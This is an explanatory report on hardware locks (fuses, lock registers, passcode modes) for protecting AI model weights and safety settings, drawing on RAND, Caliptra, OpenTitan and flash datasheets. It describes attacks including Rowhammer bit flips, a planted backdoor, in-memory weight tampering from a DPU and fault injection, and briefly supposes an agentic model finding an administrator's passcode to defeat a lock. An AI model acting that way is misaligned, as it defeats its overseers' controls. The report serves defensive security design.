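# Hardware locks for AI model weights: permanent fuses and passcode-unlocked lock registers

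## What would a hardware lock protect in an AI system?

A hardware lock is a mechanism inside a chip that blocks attempts to change or read data stored on the chip. Makers of flash memories, microcontrollers and security chips have built such locks for decades, mostly to keep a device's start-up code from being changed or its secret keys from being read. In an AI system, a lock could also protect the model's weights and its safety configuration. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, which determine how it computes its output. The safety configuration is the settings outside the weights that limit the model's use. Few makers of AI accelerators (the chips that run large models, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) document locks made for weights, so most of the evidence on how well such locks work comes from smaller and older devices.

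Designers can choose between two basic kinds of lock, fuses and lock registers. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit that a physical process changes once, and the chip has no circuit for changing it back. A maker burns a row of fuses to record a key, a fingerprint of some data, or a setting that should stay fixed for every later owner of the device. A lock register holds rewritable lock bits that the hardware checks before allowing a write, a read or debug access (a test connection through which an engineer can read or control the chip's insides). Anyone who supplies the right passcode, a secret value that the hardware checks, can clear those bits and reopen the lock.

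### Weights and safety configuration

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, computing power and engineering. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

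Safety configuration is a looser category that includes filters on questions and answers, the thresholds at which those filters act, the list of model versions a machine may run, and rules about who may use the model for what. If a filter blocks any answer with a danger score above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the threshold to 1 switches the filter off without changing any weights.

Some safety behaviour is stored in the weights, though. A model that declines to help build a weapon usually does so because training shaped its weights that way, and further training can undo the refusal. In a joint paper on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that providers can no longer enforce their own safeguards on every copy, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight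 AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Locking only the filters or only the weights therefore leaves some of the system's safeguards exposed.

The same paper recommends that organisations keep input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and rate limits quick to update, because retraining may lag behind new threats. This is sensible advice, and it weighs against making those settings permanent.

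### Secret, unaltered, usable

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI system, these mean keeping the weights secret, keeping the weights and settings unaltered, and keeping the system usable by the people who depend on it. A lock can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A company that sells access to a private model worries first about secrecy. A hospital that runs a freely published model has no secret weights to protect, but it has good reason to care whether the copy on its server matches the published one. If a faulty update stops a machine from starting, the weights stay secret but nobody can use the system.

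Work on AI security has covered confidentiality, integrity and availability unevenly. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, leaving out integrity and availability. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also treats alteration as a danger because it can degrade a model or serve a targeted attack. Availability is often left out. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for running private models on other people's machines that does not cover attacks on availability. This omission matters particularly for permanent locks because a fuse burnt by mistake cannot be restored.

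Integrity is not an easy aim, because an attacker can damage a model without rewriting many weights. In 2025 a team found that flipping one bit in one weight could cause a massive loss of accuracy, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The effect depends on which bit is flipped. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is large enough to overwhelm the contributions of neighbouring weights. The team flipped bits with a technique called Rowhammer, which reads one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from the rows beside it.

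NVIDIA's standard defense against Rowhammer was error-correcting memory, which repairs isolated bit flips. By August 2026, Toronto researchers had bypassed error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. With correction switched on, they could still force one card to reset every two hours, killing everything running on it. Rowhammer therefore threatens both integrity and availability.

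Subtler changes do not affect a model's accuracy. In an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

### Memory, digests and start-up checks

Volatile memory, such as the fast working memory on a GPU, loses its contents when the power goes off. Non-volatile memory, such as flash, disks and fuses, keeps its contents. A machine that runs a model therefore holds the weights at least twice, as a file in non-volatile storage and as a working copy that it loads into volatile memory at each start. A register is a much smaller store, often 32 or 64 bits, wired directly into the chip's logic. Most registers are also volatile, so a lock register commonly returns to a default state at power-on and has to be set again.

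A machine can tell whether a file has changed by computing its digest, a short fixed-length fingerprint produced by a cryptographic hash function. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same digest under the hash functions now in standard use. A digest doesn't show who approved the file, so the developer adds a signature, which is made with a private key and can be checked by anyone who has the matching public key.

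At start-up, a chip uses these pieces in a chain of checks. On a typical chip, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory that was fixed at the factory. This code reads a digest of the maker's public key from the fuses, computes the digest of the public key that came with the firmware (the device's built-in low-level software), and halts if the two differ. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware checks the next layer in the same way, and so on up to the program that loads the model, which can check the weights before it copies them into working memory. The read-only code and the fuses form the root of trust, the small part of the chip that every later check depends on and that users have to trust because nothing else checks it.

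A chip can also send outsiders a signed statement, called an attestation, about which hardware and software it is running. Attestation needs three parties, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*: the vendor endorses the device's identity before shipping it, the device produces signed claims, and a verifier compares those claims with a policy. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a version on its Blackwell GPUs. The factory fuses a private signing key into each GPU, where software cannot read it. At start-up, a remote service checks signed reports from the GPU and the main processor against known-good values. If everything matches, the machine can receive the keys that decrypt the model.

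### Why fuses lock something small

In none of these arrangements do the fuses hold the weights. The arithmetic explains why. A model of 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, occupies

70 × 10^9 × 8 = 5.6 × 10^11 bits, or 70 GB.

A SHA-384 hash digest is 384 bits long, whatever the size of the file. Burning the weights themselves into fuses would take about 1.5 billion times as many fuses as burning their digest, and the chip could then only ever run that one model, which its developer may want to replace within the year. RAND already put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024, and one terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits.

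A chip can also keep the 70 GB of weights secret by protecting only a 256-bit key, if the weights are encrypted with the standard cipher AES-256. The chip must prevent anyone from reading or changing the key, whereas the digest can be public as long as nobody can change it.

A designer still has to decide whether to fuse a digest of the weights or of a public key. A digest of the weights permanently ties the chip to one exact model. Fusing a digest of a public key is far more practical, because it fixes only who may approve a model, and the holder of the private key can sign a corrected version without burning more fuses. However, a thief who steals the private key can approve any model, and the permanence of the fuses does nothing to prevent this.

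Computing the digest also takes time. A machine that hashes 5 GB a second needs 14 seconds for 70 GB, which is acceptable once at start-up but far too slow before every answer. The natural design therefore checks the file when loading it and does not recheck the working copy afterwards, unless the chip can check weights during use.

### Changing the weights after the check

Eclypsium, a security firm, targeted that working copy in a demonstration. On 29 October 2026 it published a report on tampering with the machines that run AI models. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the firm's own account, presents NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), the report describes an "integrity gap" in which a component with enough privileges can alter the weights in memory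 after the normal checks have finished.

The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform. According to the CNN story that Scripps News carried, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of two auxiliary computers in data centres: the data processing unit (DPU), which handles networking and similar tasks for a server, or the baseboard management controller, which staff use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can directly read and modify the server's memory, including the model's weights. The attack takes less than a minute, and the person using the model sees nothing unusual.

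The altered models gave specific kinds of bad answers. One assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium also warned that a small change could quietly bias a model that writes code towards weakening security checks or choosing an unsafe component (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

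An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack path. Both points seem fair. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent hardware experts who reviewed Eclypsium's findings for CNN, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without going through its main processor. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in raising alarm, but both reviewers found its work credible.

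The coverage does not say how often real data centres leave the necessary settings off, but there are known ways in. The security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in baseboard management controllers in the summer of 2026, and Scripps News reports that attackers could use them to reach the systems Eclypsium attacked. In an earlier talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, the Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov showed how to bypass the start-up check on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the host server's memory from the DPU.

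A fused digest would not have caught this attack, because the weights file on disk never changed and would have passed its check at the next startup. A lock on the path to memory would have stopped it, but that lock is a setting that someone can leave open.

### Who the attackers are

RAND groups attackers by capability into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. OC3 covers crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than a hundred a year. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to the five categories of attacker.

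Later publications still use the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, keeps OC1 to OC5 and only renames the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds a detailed standard on the top level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) uses the same level as its design target.

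Capability is only half of what a lock designer needs to know. The other half is where the attacker stands.

A remote intruder can act only through software. Both kinds of lock can work well against this attacker, because the hardware can block a command even from an account with high privileges, provided the intruder has not found the passcode. Employees and contractors may already hold passcodes, signing keys or the right to change settings, and the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

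The model itself also belongs on the list of possible attackers. A model that works as an agent, running commands on the computers around it, may have the same access as a remote intruder without having to break in. Scripps News mentions multiple reports of AI agents going rogue and attacking governments and companies. If such a model can read the file where an administrator keeps the passcode, a lock register would do little to stop it, whereas a burnt fuse has no passcode to find. RAND's categories describe human operations, so a designer has to judge where the model falls on the scale.

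A thief who has taken a server has physical access to the chip and can work on it unobserved for weeks. The thief can try fault injection, which means disturbing the chip with voltage, electromagnetic pulses or light so that it makes an error. A state agency can do this with better laboratories, and can also recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely infeasible for attackers below OC4 and feasible for states.

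A developer that lets a customer run its private model on the customer's own machines needs protection from that customer, who has legitimate physical access to the chip. NVIDIA's zero-trust design treats the machine's administrator as someone who might extract the weights. Owners do attack their own chips. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher used voltage faults to write supposedly unwritable fuses on an NVIDIA accelerator die.

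### Copies elsewhere

Even a lock that withstands everyone on that list applies to only one device. If an unencrypted copy of the weights exists anywhere else, whoever holds it can run it on other hardware without the lock or the original machine's safety configuration. Copying 70 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over nine minutes.

Copies of the weights might also leak from many places. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over a network, and installation at another organisation's site. It lists less secure extra copies among the ways attackers get around a good defence, and says that at least one of the most capable models of its day has already leaked irreversibly. Locking the chips at a customer's site does not protect a researcher's copy at headquarters. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave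 the place where the weights are stored would partly help, and RAND recommends one from SL4 upwards. At one megabit per second, the nine-minute transfer would take six and a half days, long enough that someone may notice it.

Encryption protects against theft more directly, since a stolen file is useless without its key. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves by attestation that it meets the developer's conditions. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge, checks the signed reply, and seals the decryption key to that launch of the software. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the 91 checks in its public test suite use synthetic evidence and so provide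 little evidence about real hardware.

This ties the file to approved machines in general, which is much better than locking it to one machine. The protection still depends on the chips, because the broker cannot distinguish a genuine device from an attacker who has extracted a device's signing key. Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on such chips have been documented. A developer who later withdraws permission also cannot recall weights that someone has already decrypted and copied.

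A hardware lock can still protect a model's integrity after the developer has published it. A hospital running a published model, for example, gains from a lock that prevents changes to its own copy, whatever anyone else does with theirs. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model, but that is right only for secrecy.

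## How does a fuse lock work, and what makes it permanent?

A fuse stores a bit as a tiny piece of conductor or insulator that is either intact or damaged. Programming the fuse damages this piece, and the chip cannot repair it, whereas ordinary memory stores a bit as an electrical state that the next write replaces. While the chip is running, however, its logic uses a copy of the fuse's value, and that copy is not permanent.

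### Burning a bit

An electrically blown fuse, or eFuse, is a narrow strip of silicon or metal that joins two wider terminals. To burn it, a circuit drives a large current through the strip, and the moving electrons push atoms along until the strip thins or breaks, raising its initially low resistance. This process, called electromigration, also slowly wears out wiring elsewhere on the chip, so designers make the fuse weak enough to fail long before anything else does. IBM introduced eFuses in 2004, at first so that a chip could retune itself or work around a failing part.

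An antifuse starts as an open circuit, typically two conductors separated by a very thin oxide layer. A voltage pulse too high for the oxide to withstand breaks it down and leaves a permanent conducting path. Fuses and antifuses are interchangeable for the chip's logic because each gives a bit that starts as 0 and can become 1.

Burning a fuse can go wrong. All About Circuits, an electronics trade publication, warns that too long a pulse can overheat the fuse block and damage nearby circuitry, and recommends a second, independent timer to cut the pulse off. It also recommends keeping the programming circuit off until software writes a specific pattern to a protected register, so that one bit flipped by noise or a cosmic ray can't start a burn. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, part of the documentation for an open security chip design, warns that a reset during programming can corrupt the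 stored values.

### Fuses in name only

Some datasheets use the word "fuse" for cells that an engineer can rewrite. On AVR microcontrollers, for example, the "fuses" are configuration bits in ordinary non-volatile memory, and anyone with a suitable programming tool can usually set and clear them. Such a cell stores its bit as electric charge trapped on an insulated piece of silicon, and a suitable voltage removes the charge.

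A maker can still build a one-way lock from erasable cells by leaving out the erase circuit or blocking access to it. The lock's permanence then depends on the surrounding logic, because the cells are still physically reversible. It can be hard for a buyer to tell such a lock from one whose cells are physically permanent, as with CryptoMemory, a family of secure memory chips. Microchip's *Security Fuses* describes four fuses that lock parts of the chip's configuration as it moves from the factory to the card manufacturer and then to personalisation. Microchip blows one before shipping. Customers must blow the other three in a fixed order, and an attempt out of sequence fails. A blown fuse reads as 0, the reverse of the usual convention.

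Microchip states that nobody can reset these fuses once they have blown. Either physical fuses or erasable cells behind a one-way circuit could behave this way. Both protect equally well against an intruder who can only send commands, but someone choosing a chip to withstand laboratory attacks would want to know which it uses.

### From fuse to register

When the power comes on, a sensing circuit measures each fuse's resistance, converts it to a 0 or 1, and passes the bit to a register. In OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the fuse controller does this once per power cycle for values that the hardware needs constantly, such as configuration bits and keys. It reads larger, rarely used areas only on demand.

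Open Se Cura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, which describes the same controller, gives the order of events:

1. At reset, the controller sends safe default values to the rest of the chip. For a setting that controls access, the default should be "no access".
2. It reads the fuses and fills its registers, but keeps sending the defaults.
3. It recomputes a digest over each area that holds hardware settings or secrets and compares it with a digest stored in the fuses.
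4. It releases the register values to the rest of the chip. Any area that failed its check stays at the default.

From then on, the chip acts on the copy. The registers are ordinary rewritable flip-flops, so a disturbance that changes the copy changes the chip's behaviour, even though every fuse stays as the maker burnt it. Attackers have targeted the sensing step for the same reason. Open Se Cura therefore protects the registers too. Its controller keeps 8 check bits for every 64 bits of copied data, recomputes the digests at irregular intervals, and rereads the fuses to compare them with the registers. If any check fails, the controller raises an alarm and returns all its outputs to the safe defaults.

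Some chips do less to guard against fuse errors. Microchip's *Fuse Integrity Checking* describes a controller that copies its fuses into 32-bit registers at start-up and checks the integrity of one reserved area at that moment. If it finds an inconsistency, it sets an error flag and can interrupt the processor, but the software determines what happens next.

The copy also delays the effect of a burn. On OpenTitan, a newly burnt value in one of the copied areas takes effect only at the next power cycle, so a factory has to restart a device before it can test whether a lock works. Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes another of the company's controllers, which instead reloads its registers after each burn as well as at power-on, and lets firmware trigger a reload at any time.

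Sometimes a chip doesn't even follow the copy. Qualcomm's *QFPROM fuses* lists a fuse that disables tracing and performance monitoring on the application processor, along with a set of registers that can override it. The restriction therefore isn't permanent, even though the fuse is. Evaluating a fuse lock requires checking what else can change the signal between the fuse and the circuit it controls.

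### What one-way bits can express

Since a bit can go from 0 to 1 and never back, a row of fuses can move from pattern A to pattern B only if every 1 in A is also a 1 in B. Written as a bit-by-bit operation, the condition is

A AND B = A.

The fuse-writing command in CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* enforces this rule by failing if a request would turn an existing 1 into a 0. The command is part of Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips from CHIPS Alliance, which is an open-source hardware group under the Linux Foundation.

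The rule stops anyone from unburning a bit, but it doesn't stop them from burning more. Suppose a designer used a single bit, with 0 meaning "run only signed models" and 1 meaning "run any model". An attacker who could trigger one burn would open the chip for good. Two bits solve the problem. Let 01 mean "signed models only" and 10 mean "any model", and have the chip refuse to start on 11. A blank chip, at 00, can take either path:

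00 → 01 → 11

00 → 10 → 11

From 01, an attacker can only burn the remaining fuse, which gives the invalid setting 11 and ruins the chip. They can't reach 10, the other valid setting, because that would require turning the right-hand bit back to 0. The code therefore turns an attack on integrity into an attack on availability, which is usually a good tradeoff but occasionally a terrible one if people depend on the machine.

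The same method works for longer codes if every valid pattern has the same number of 1s. For example, four bits have six patterns with exactly two 1s, and burning another bit in any of them gives three 1s, which is invalid. This protection reduces the number of usable settings from sixteen to six.

When a device should move through stages in order, designers choose bit patterns so that burning more bits turns one stage's pattern into the next. The two-bit life-cycle code in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* uses 00 for a blank device, 01 for manufacturing and 11 for production, and leaves 10 undefined. Each legitimate step burns one more bit, and a production device can't return to manufacturing because a burned bit can't be reset.

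An ordered code, in which setting another bit can turn one valid value into another, can cause trouble when the choice should be exclusive. Caliptra checks firmware with both a conventional signature and one designed to resist quantum computers, and a small fuse field records whether the device expects ML-DSA or LMS for the second. In the worked example in CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, ML-DSA is 01 and LMS is 11, so setting one more logical bit switches a device from ML-DSA to LMS. The fused key digest, rather than the code, probably limits the damage. The digest covers a record that includes the key type, so the switched device would most likely reject its own firmware rather than accept an attacker's.

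It also matters whether burning a fuse turns a protection on or off. Caliptra has a fuse that, once burned, permanently disables its check against old firmware, so in this case permanence helps the attacker. CHIPS Alliance kept this arrangement for compatibility and tells makers never to burn the fuse on production devices. Caliptra also includes the fuse's value in the measurements it signs for attestation, so a remote verifier can detect that the fuse has been burned.

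Fuses can implement a reversible lock even though each bit can be burnt only once. Caliptra can record who owns a device, and CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* describes a row of fuses in which every change of ownership state burns the next bit. The state is unlocked when the number of burnt bits is even and locked when it is odd. A row of 256 bits therefore allows 128 cycles of locking and unlocking, after which the state can no longer change.

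### Caliptra's fuse map

Caliptra is a useful example because its documents are public and its scope includes data-centre processors, GPUs and other accelerators. The reference fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* includes the following fields:

| Field | Space | What burning it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor key digests | 16 slots of 384 bits | Fixes whose firmware the chip accepts |
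| Owner key digest | 384 bits | Fixes which owner must also sign the firmware |
| Revocation bits | Three 32-bit fields per slot | Bars individual keys |
| Runtime firmware version | 128 bits | Bars older firmware |
| Factory secret | 512 bits | Gives the device its identity |
| Owner-added randomness | Four fields of 64 bits | Gives the device a fresh identity |

The map also has room for eight digests of keys that can reopen debug access, which is a recovery path.

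**Vendor keys.** Each of the sixteen slots holds a digest of a list of public keys, so together they take up only 6,144 bits. According to the boot-code specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, each digest covers up to four conventional keys, together with either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. Sixteen slots could therefore cover up to 64 conventional keys. Caliptra has only one register for a vendor digest, so at power-up the boot code of a companion microcontroller selects a slot and copies its digest into that register. Caliptra's boot code then checks the firmware's key list against that digest.

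Could an attacker burn extra bits in a slot until it matched a key of their own? About half of the 384 bits in a digest are already 1s. The attacker would need a key whose digest has a 1 in all of those roughly 192 places, and a random digest has one in each place with probability 1/2. The chance for any one key is

(1/2)^192 ≈ 1.6 × 10^−58,

so the search is hopeless. Extra burns could only make the slot useless. A blank slot has no such protection, because any digest can go into a row of zeros.

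Designers therefore add write locks to the fuses themselves. Caliptra and OpenTitan both divide their fuses into partitions, each with a field for a digest of its contents. Writing that digest locks the partition, and the controller then blocks all further burns there, except that Caliptra lets a maker destroy some secrets when it retires the device. On OpenTitan the digest is always readable, so a factory can confirm that the lock worked and scrap the part if it didn't.

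A partition lock applies to the whole partition, though. In the reference map, vendor slots 1 to 15 share a partition with the owner key digest. If the maker locks that partition while some slots are empty, it can't add keys to them later. Leaving the partition open keeps that option, but the maker then has to trust everyone who can issue a burn command.

**Revocation.** If someone steals a signing key, the vendor burns that key's revocation bit, and the boot code then rejects everything signed with the key, including the vendor's own releases. The vendor must re-sign its firmware with another key from the list. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing two copies of each LMS revocation bit in case a fuse fails to burn, but the field has only 32 bits. Unless the hardware stores the second copies elsewhere, a vendor that lists 32 LMS keys could revoke only 16 of them.

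**Device secrets.** Caliptra stores its factory secret scrambled in the fuses. At a cold start, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the device's identity keys from it and clears the unscrambled copy, so software can never read it. Since a thief might have copied the secret before delivery, an owner can burn new random data into the device on arrival, and the device then derives a new identity from both the secret and the new data. The space for this data is limited, and the previous owner of a second-hand machine may have used it up.

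A burned fuse can't be reset, so the chip destroys a secret by burning every remaining 0 in its field to 1. The resulting row of 1s carries no information, and nobody can write a new secret in the same place.

### Counting versions

A signature proves that the vendor once approved the firmware, but not that it still does. If an old release has a known vulnerability, an attacker who controls the storage can reinstall it, and its signature will still be valid. A version counter stored in fuses defends against this. The boot code compares the version number in the signed firmware with the counter and refuses to run the firmware if its number is lower.

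Fuses can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which turns a 1 back into a 0. Designers instead count the number of burnt bits: 0001 is one, 0011 is two, and 0111 is three. Engineers call this a thermometer code, because the row of 1s only rises. Each step uses one bit. As a binary number, Caliptra's 128-bit field for runtime firmware could hold more than 10^38 values, but the newer wording of the boot-code specification describes it as a bitmap, as CHIPS Alliance notes beside the field, so it can rise only 128 times.

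Even the figure of 128 holds only if each bit has enough physical fuses behind it. Some fuses fail to burn properly, and error-correcting codes, the usual remedy, don't work on a counter. With a single parity bit, for example, 0001 needs a parity of 1 and 0011 needs a parity of 0, so going from the first to the second would require unburning the parity bit. CHIPS Alliance instead recommends three copies of every bit, with the boot code or hardware treating the bit as 1 if any copy is 1. This suits fuses because they are much more likely to stick at 0 than to turn into a 1 by themselves, but a false 1 in any one copy is enough to raise the floor.

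Three copies of 128 bits need 384 physical fuses. Fitting all three copies into the 128-bit field would limit the counter to 42, below Caliptra's required minimum of 64. The reference boot code writes the field into Caliptra's registers without decoding any copies, so the 128-step figure depends on the underlying hardware providing them.

The 128 steps last more than ten years if the vendor uses one a month, and about two and a half years if it uses one a week. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* separates the version a release carries from the floor, which is the lowest version the device will accept. A device can run version 10 with the floor still at 7, so its operator can go back to version 8 if version 10 causes problems. Only raising the floor burns fuse bits. For Caliptra's own runtime firmware, the floor follows the version number of the firmware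 the device has accepted, so the vendor can save steps by raising that number only in releases that fix a security hole.

An accidental increase in the floor can't be reversed. If a release meant to raise the floor from 5 to 6 raises it to 60 instead, the device permanently loses 54 extra steps and refuses all firmware numbered below 60. The only remedy is a new release numbered 60 or higher. When the bits run out, the device still enforces the highest floor, but the counter can no longer block a flawed release at that level, so the vendor would have to revoke the key that signed it.

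An intruder who could raise the counter at will could disable a device by setting the minimum version higher than any existing release. Caliptra's design therefore lets only read-only boot code burn version fuses, before any updatable software runs, and only when a signed image calls for it. A power cut during the burn can't lower the count, and the boot code finishes the burn at the next start.

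Other chips use similar counters. Microchip documents a 255-bit thermometer counter that the hardware decodes into an 8-bit number for firmware to read. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for accelerators, lets host software read a device's security version from its fuses. The device rejects firmware with a lower security version.

### Fusing a model or fusing a signer

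Caliptra's reference map has no field set aside for model weights, so using it to lock a model means adapting a design made for firmware. But besides the fields above, the map has sixteen 256-bit fields for non-secret data of the chip maker's choice, and each could hold one SHA-256 digest.

Suppose the chip maker burns the digest of a hospital's model into one of the chip's fuse fields, and the loading software checks the weights file against it at each start. This freezes every bit of the file, which rules out retraining the model to fix a dangerous answer, as well as changes that hardly affect its behaviour, such as storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16. The hospital could move to a new model by having the next field burnt, but at most fifteen times. It would also need a revocation bit for each old model, or anyone with access to the storage could bring back a discarded version whose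 digest still matched.

The digest doesn't cover filters and thresholds kept in other files, or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator loads alongside a model to change its behaviour. To lock these files too, the maker would have to include them in the digest, and then every change to a filter would use up a field.

If the fuses instead hold the digest of a public key, they permanently fix both the signature scheme and the signer. The chip will then accept any model the developer signs, including a later one with weaker safeguards. The hospital would also depend on the developer continuing to exist, since no one else could sign a correction.

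A fused key also needs a version counter, for the same reason that firmware does. Caliptra's optional counters for individual components have 32 bits each, so with the recommended three copies stored in those bits, each counter can rise ten times. That might be enough for a developer that withdraws a model once a year, but not for one that raises the minimum allowed version with every monthly update.

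The developer would probably do best to sign a short list containing the digest of the weights, the digest of the safety configuration and a version number. A machine that checks the whole list can't run new weights with an old safety configuration. Caliptra already checks a signed list like this for up to 127 pieces of firmware and other data, and a model could in principle be one of them.

Either way, software has to make the comparison. In Caliptra, read-only code checks the firmware, but software several layers up would check the model, and the vendor can update that software. If the vendor signs a new version without the check, the fused digest stays intact but has no effect. To make the model lock as permanent as the fuses, a designer would have to put the comparison into read-only code or fixed circuitry, which would also make any bugs in it impossible to fix.

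## How does a lock register with a passcode work?

Software can both set and clear a lock register, so the protection it gives depends on what the chip requires to clear it. Some chips require only an ordinary command. Others require a reset, a voltage on a pin, a passcode or a signed request.

### What reopens the lock

Locks that open on command are the weakest. Many flash memories divide their storage into blocks, each with a protection bit that one command sets and another clears. On the chips that Renesas (2022) describes, a block is usually 64 KB, and under this scheme every block is protected after a reset. Any program that can send commands to the memory can unprotect a block, so the lock guards against bugs and electrical noise but does little against an intruder.

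A lock that opens only on reset is more useful against a remote attacker. Software can close it at any time, but no command reopens it. In *Safeguarding boot code and other critical data*, the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond recommends that most users choose a version in which the protection settings stay locked until the power goes off. An AI device could keep its filter thresholds in this kind of memory and lock them at every start, before it runs the model or opens a network connection. To change the thresholds, an intruder who broke in later would have to restart the device and gain control of it before the start-up code closed the lock again.

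Some flash memories also have a write-protect pin. While the circuit board holds the pin at a low voltage, software can't change the protection settings, so a remote attacker can't open the lock unless the board lets software control the pin. Someone with physical access to the board can open it easily. Renesas notes that many chips reuse this pin as a data line in their faster four-line mode, so a designer who wants the extra speed has to give up the pin lock.

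Most flash chips keep two copies of their settings, according to Renesas. The volatile copy controls the chip, which reloads it from the non-volatile copy at each reset. One command changes only the volatile copy, so a lock opened this way closes again at the next reset. Another command changes both copies, so the change remains after a reset. Winbond also sells an irrevocable version of its lock, but it leaves the instructions out of the datasheet, so customers have to ask the company for them.

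Unlocking by command, reset or pin requires access to the machine, which can mean being able to run software on it, run it early enough, or touch the board. If the lock uses a passcode or a signature instead, the person needs to know a secret. The owner can therefore open the lock remotely, and so can anyone else who learns the secret.

### Advanced Sector Protection

Advanced Sector Protection combines several of these locks in one chip. Infineon, a German chip maker, describes it in a 2024 datasheet for a family of NOR flash, a kind of memory from which a processor can run code directly. The largest chip in the family stores 128 MB in 1,024 sectors of 128 KB. A 70 GB model would fill more than 500 of these chips, but a single sector can easily hold a digest, a public key and a file of filter settings.

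Every sector has two protection bits. The persistent bit keeps its value without power, and the dynamic bit loses it. In both, 0 means protected, so the chip allows writing or erasing in a sector only if

persistent bit AND dynamic bit = 1.

Software can change the dynamic bits at any time, so they only prevent accidents. The persistent bits give the real protection. A single volatile bit for the whole chip, which Infineon calls the PPB Lock and this report calls the master bit, determines whether they can be changed. While the master bit is 0, nobody can change any persistent bit.

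The chip has two modes for controlling the master bit:

| | Persistent mode | Password mode |
|---|---|---|
| Master bit after a reset | Open | Locked |
| What locks it | A command | A reset or a command |
| What opens it | Only a reset | Only the 64-bit passcode |

Persistent mode is the reset lock described above. In password mode, the chip starts locked and stays locked until someone sends the right passcode.

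To set up password mode, the maker writes the passcode into one-time-programmable cells, reads it back to check it, and then burns a bit that selects the mode. After that, no one can rewrite the passcode, and any attempt to read it returns all 1s. The mode bit is in a word that Infineon calls the "Lock Register". The name is confusing because the word is one-time-programmable, so it behaves like a row of fuses. Another bit in the same word selects persistent mode, and burning either bit permanently disables the other mode.

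Once the owner chooses the passcode lock, they can open and close it as often as they like, but can never remove the passcode or return to persistent mode. The choice must be permanent because, if software could change the mode, an intruder without the passcode could switch the chip to persistent mode, reset it and find the master bit open.

Leaving both mode bits unburnt is also risky. Infineon ships its chips in persistent mode with neither bit burnt. An intruder who could send commands to such a chip could burn in their own passcode, select password mode and lock the owner out permanently. A maker that doesn't want a passcode should therefore still burn the bit for persistent mode.

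The scheme blocks writing and erasing but not reading, so it protects the data's integrity but not its secrecy. The passcode unlocks the persistent bits for every sector on the chip. In Infineon's demonstration of the same scheme on a serial flash chip, the bits stay unlocked until the next power cycle. On the GL-S chips, a command can lock them again sooner, but until they are locked, any program that can access the memory can change the protection.

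Even a legitimate update carries some risk. The chip can protect sectors one at a time, but it can only clear the persistent bits all at once. To update one sector, a technician has to remove the protection from all 1,024 and then restore it on each. If the power fails in between, the chip restarts with the sectors unprotected and the master bit locked, so the technician needs the passcode again to restore the protection. Setting the dynamic bits first protects the other sectors during the update, but those bits are lost if the power fails.

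### ST's protection levels

STMicroelectronics (ST), a European chip maker, uses passcodes to control debug access, reading and writing. Its microcontrollers have a setting called readout protection (RDP), and ST's *RDP for STM32U0* describes three levels of it for one low-power family.

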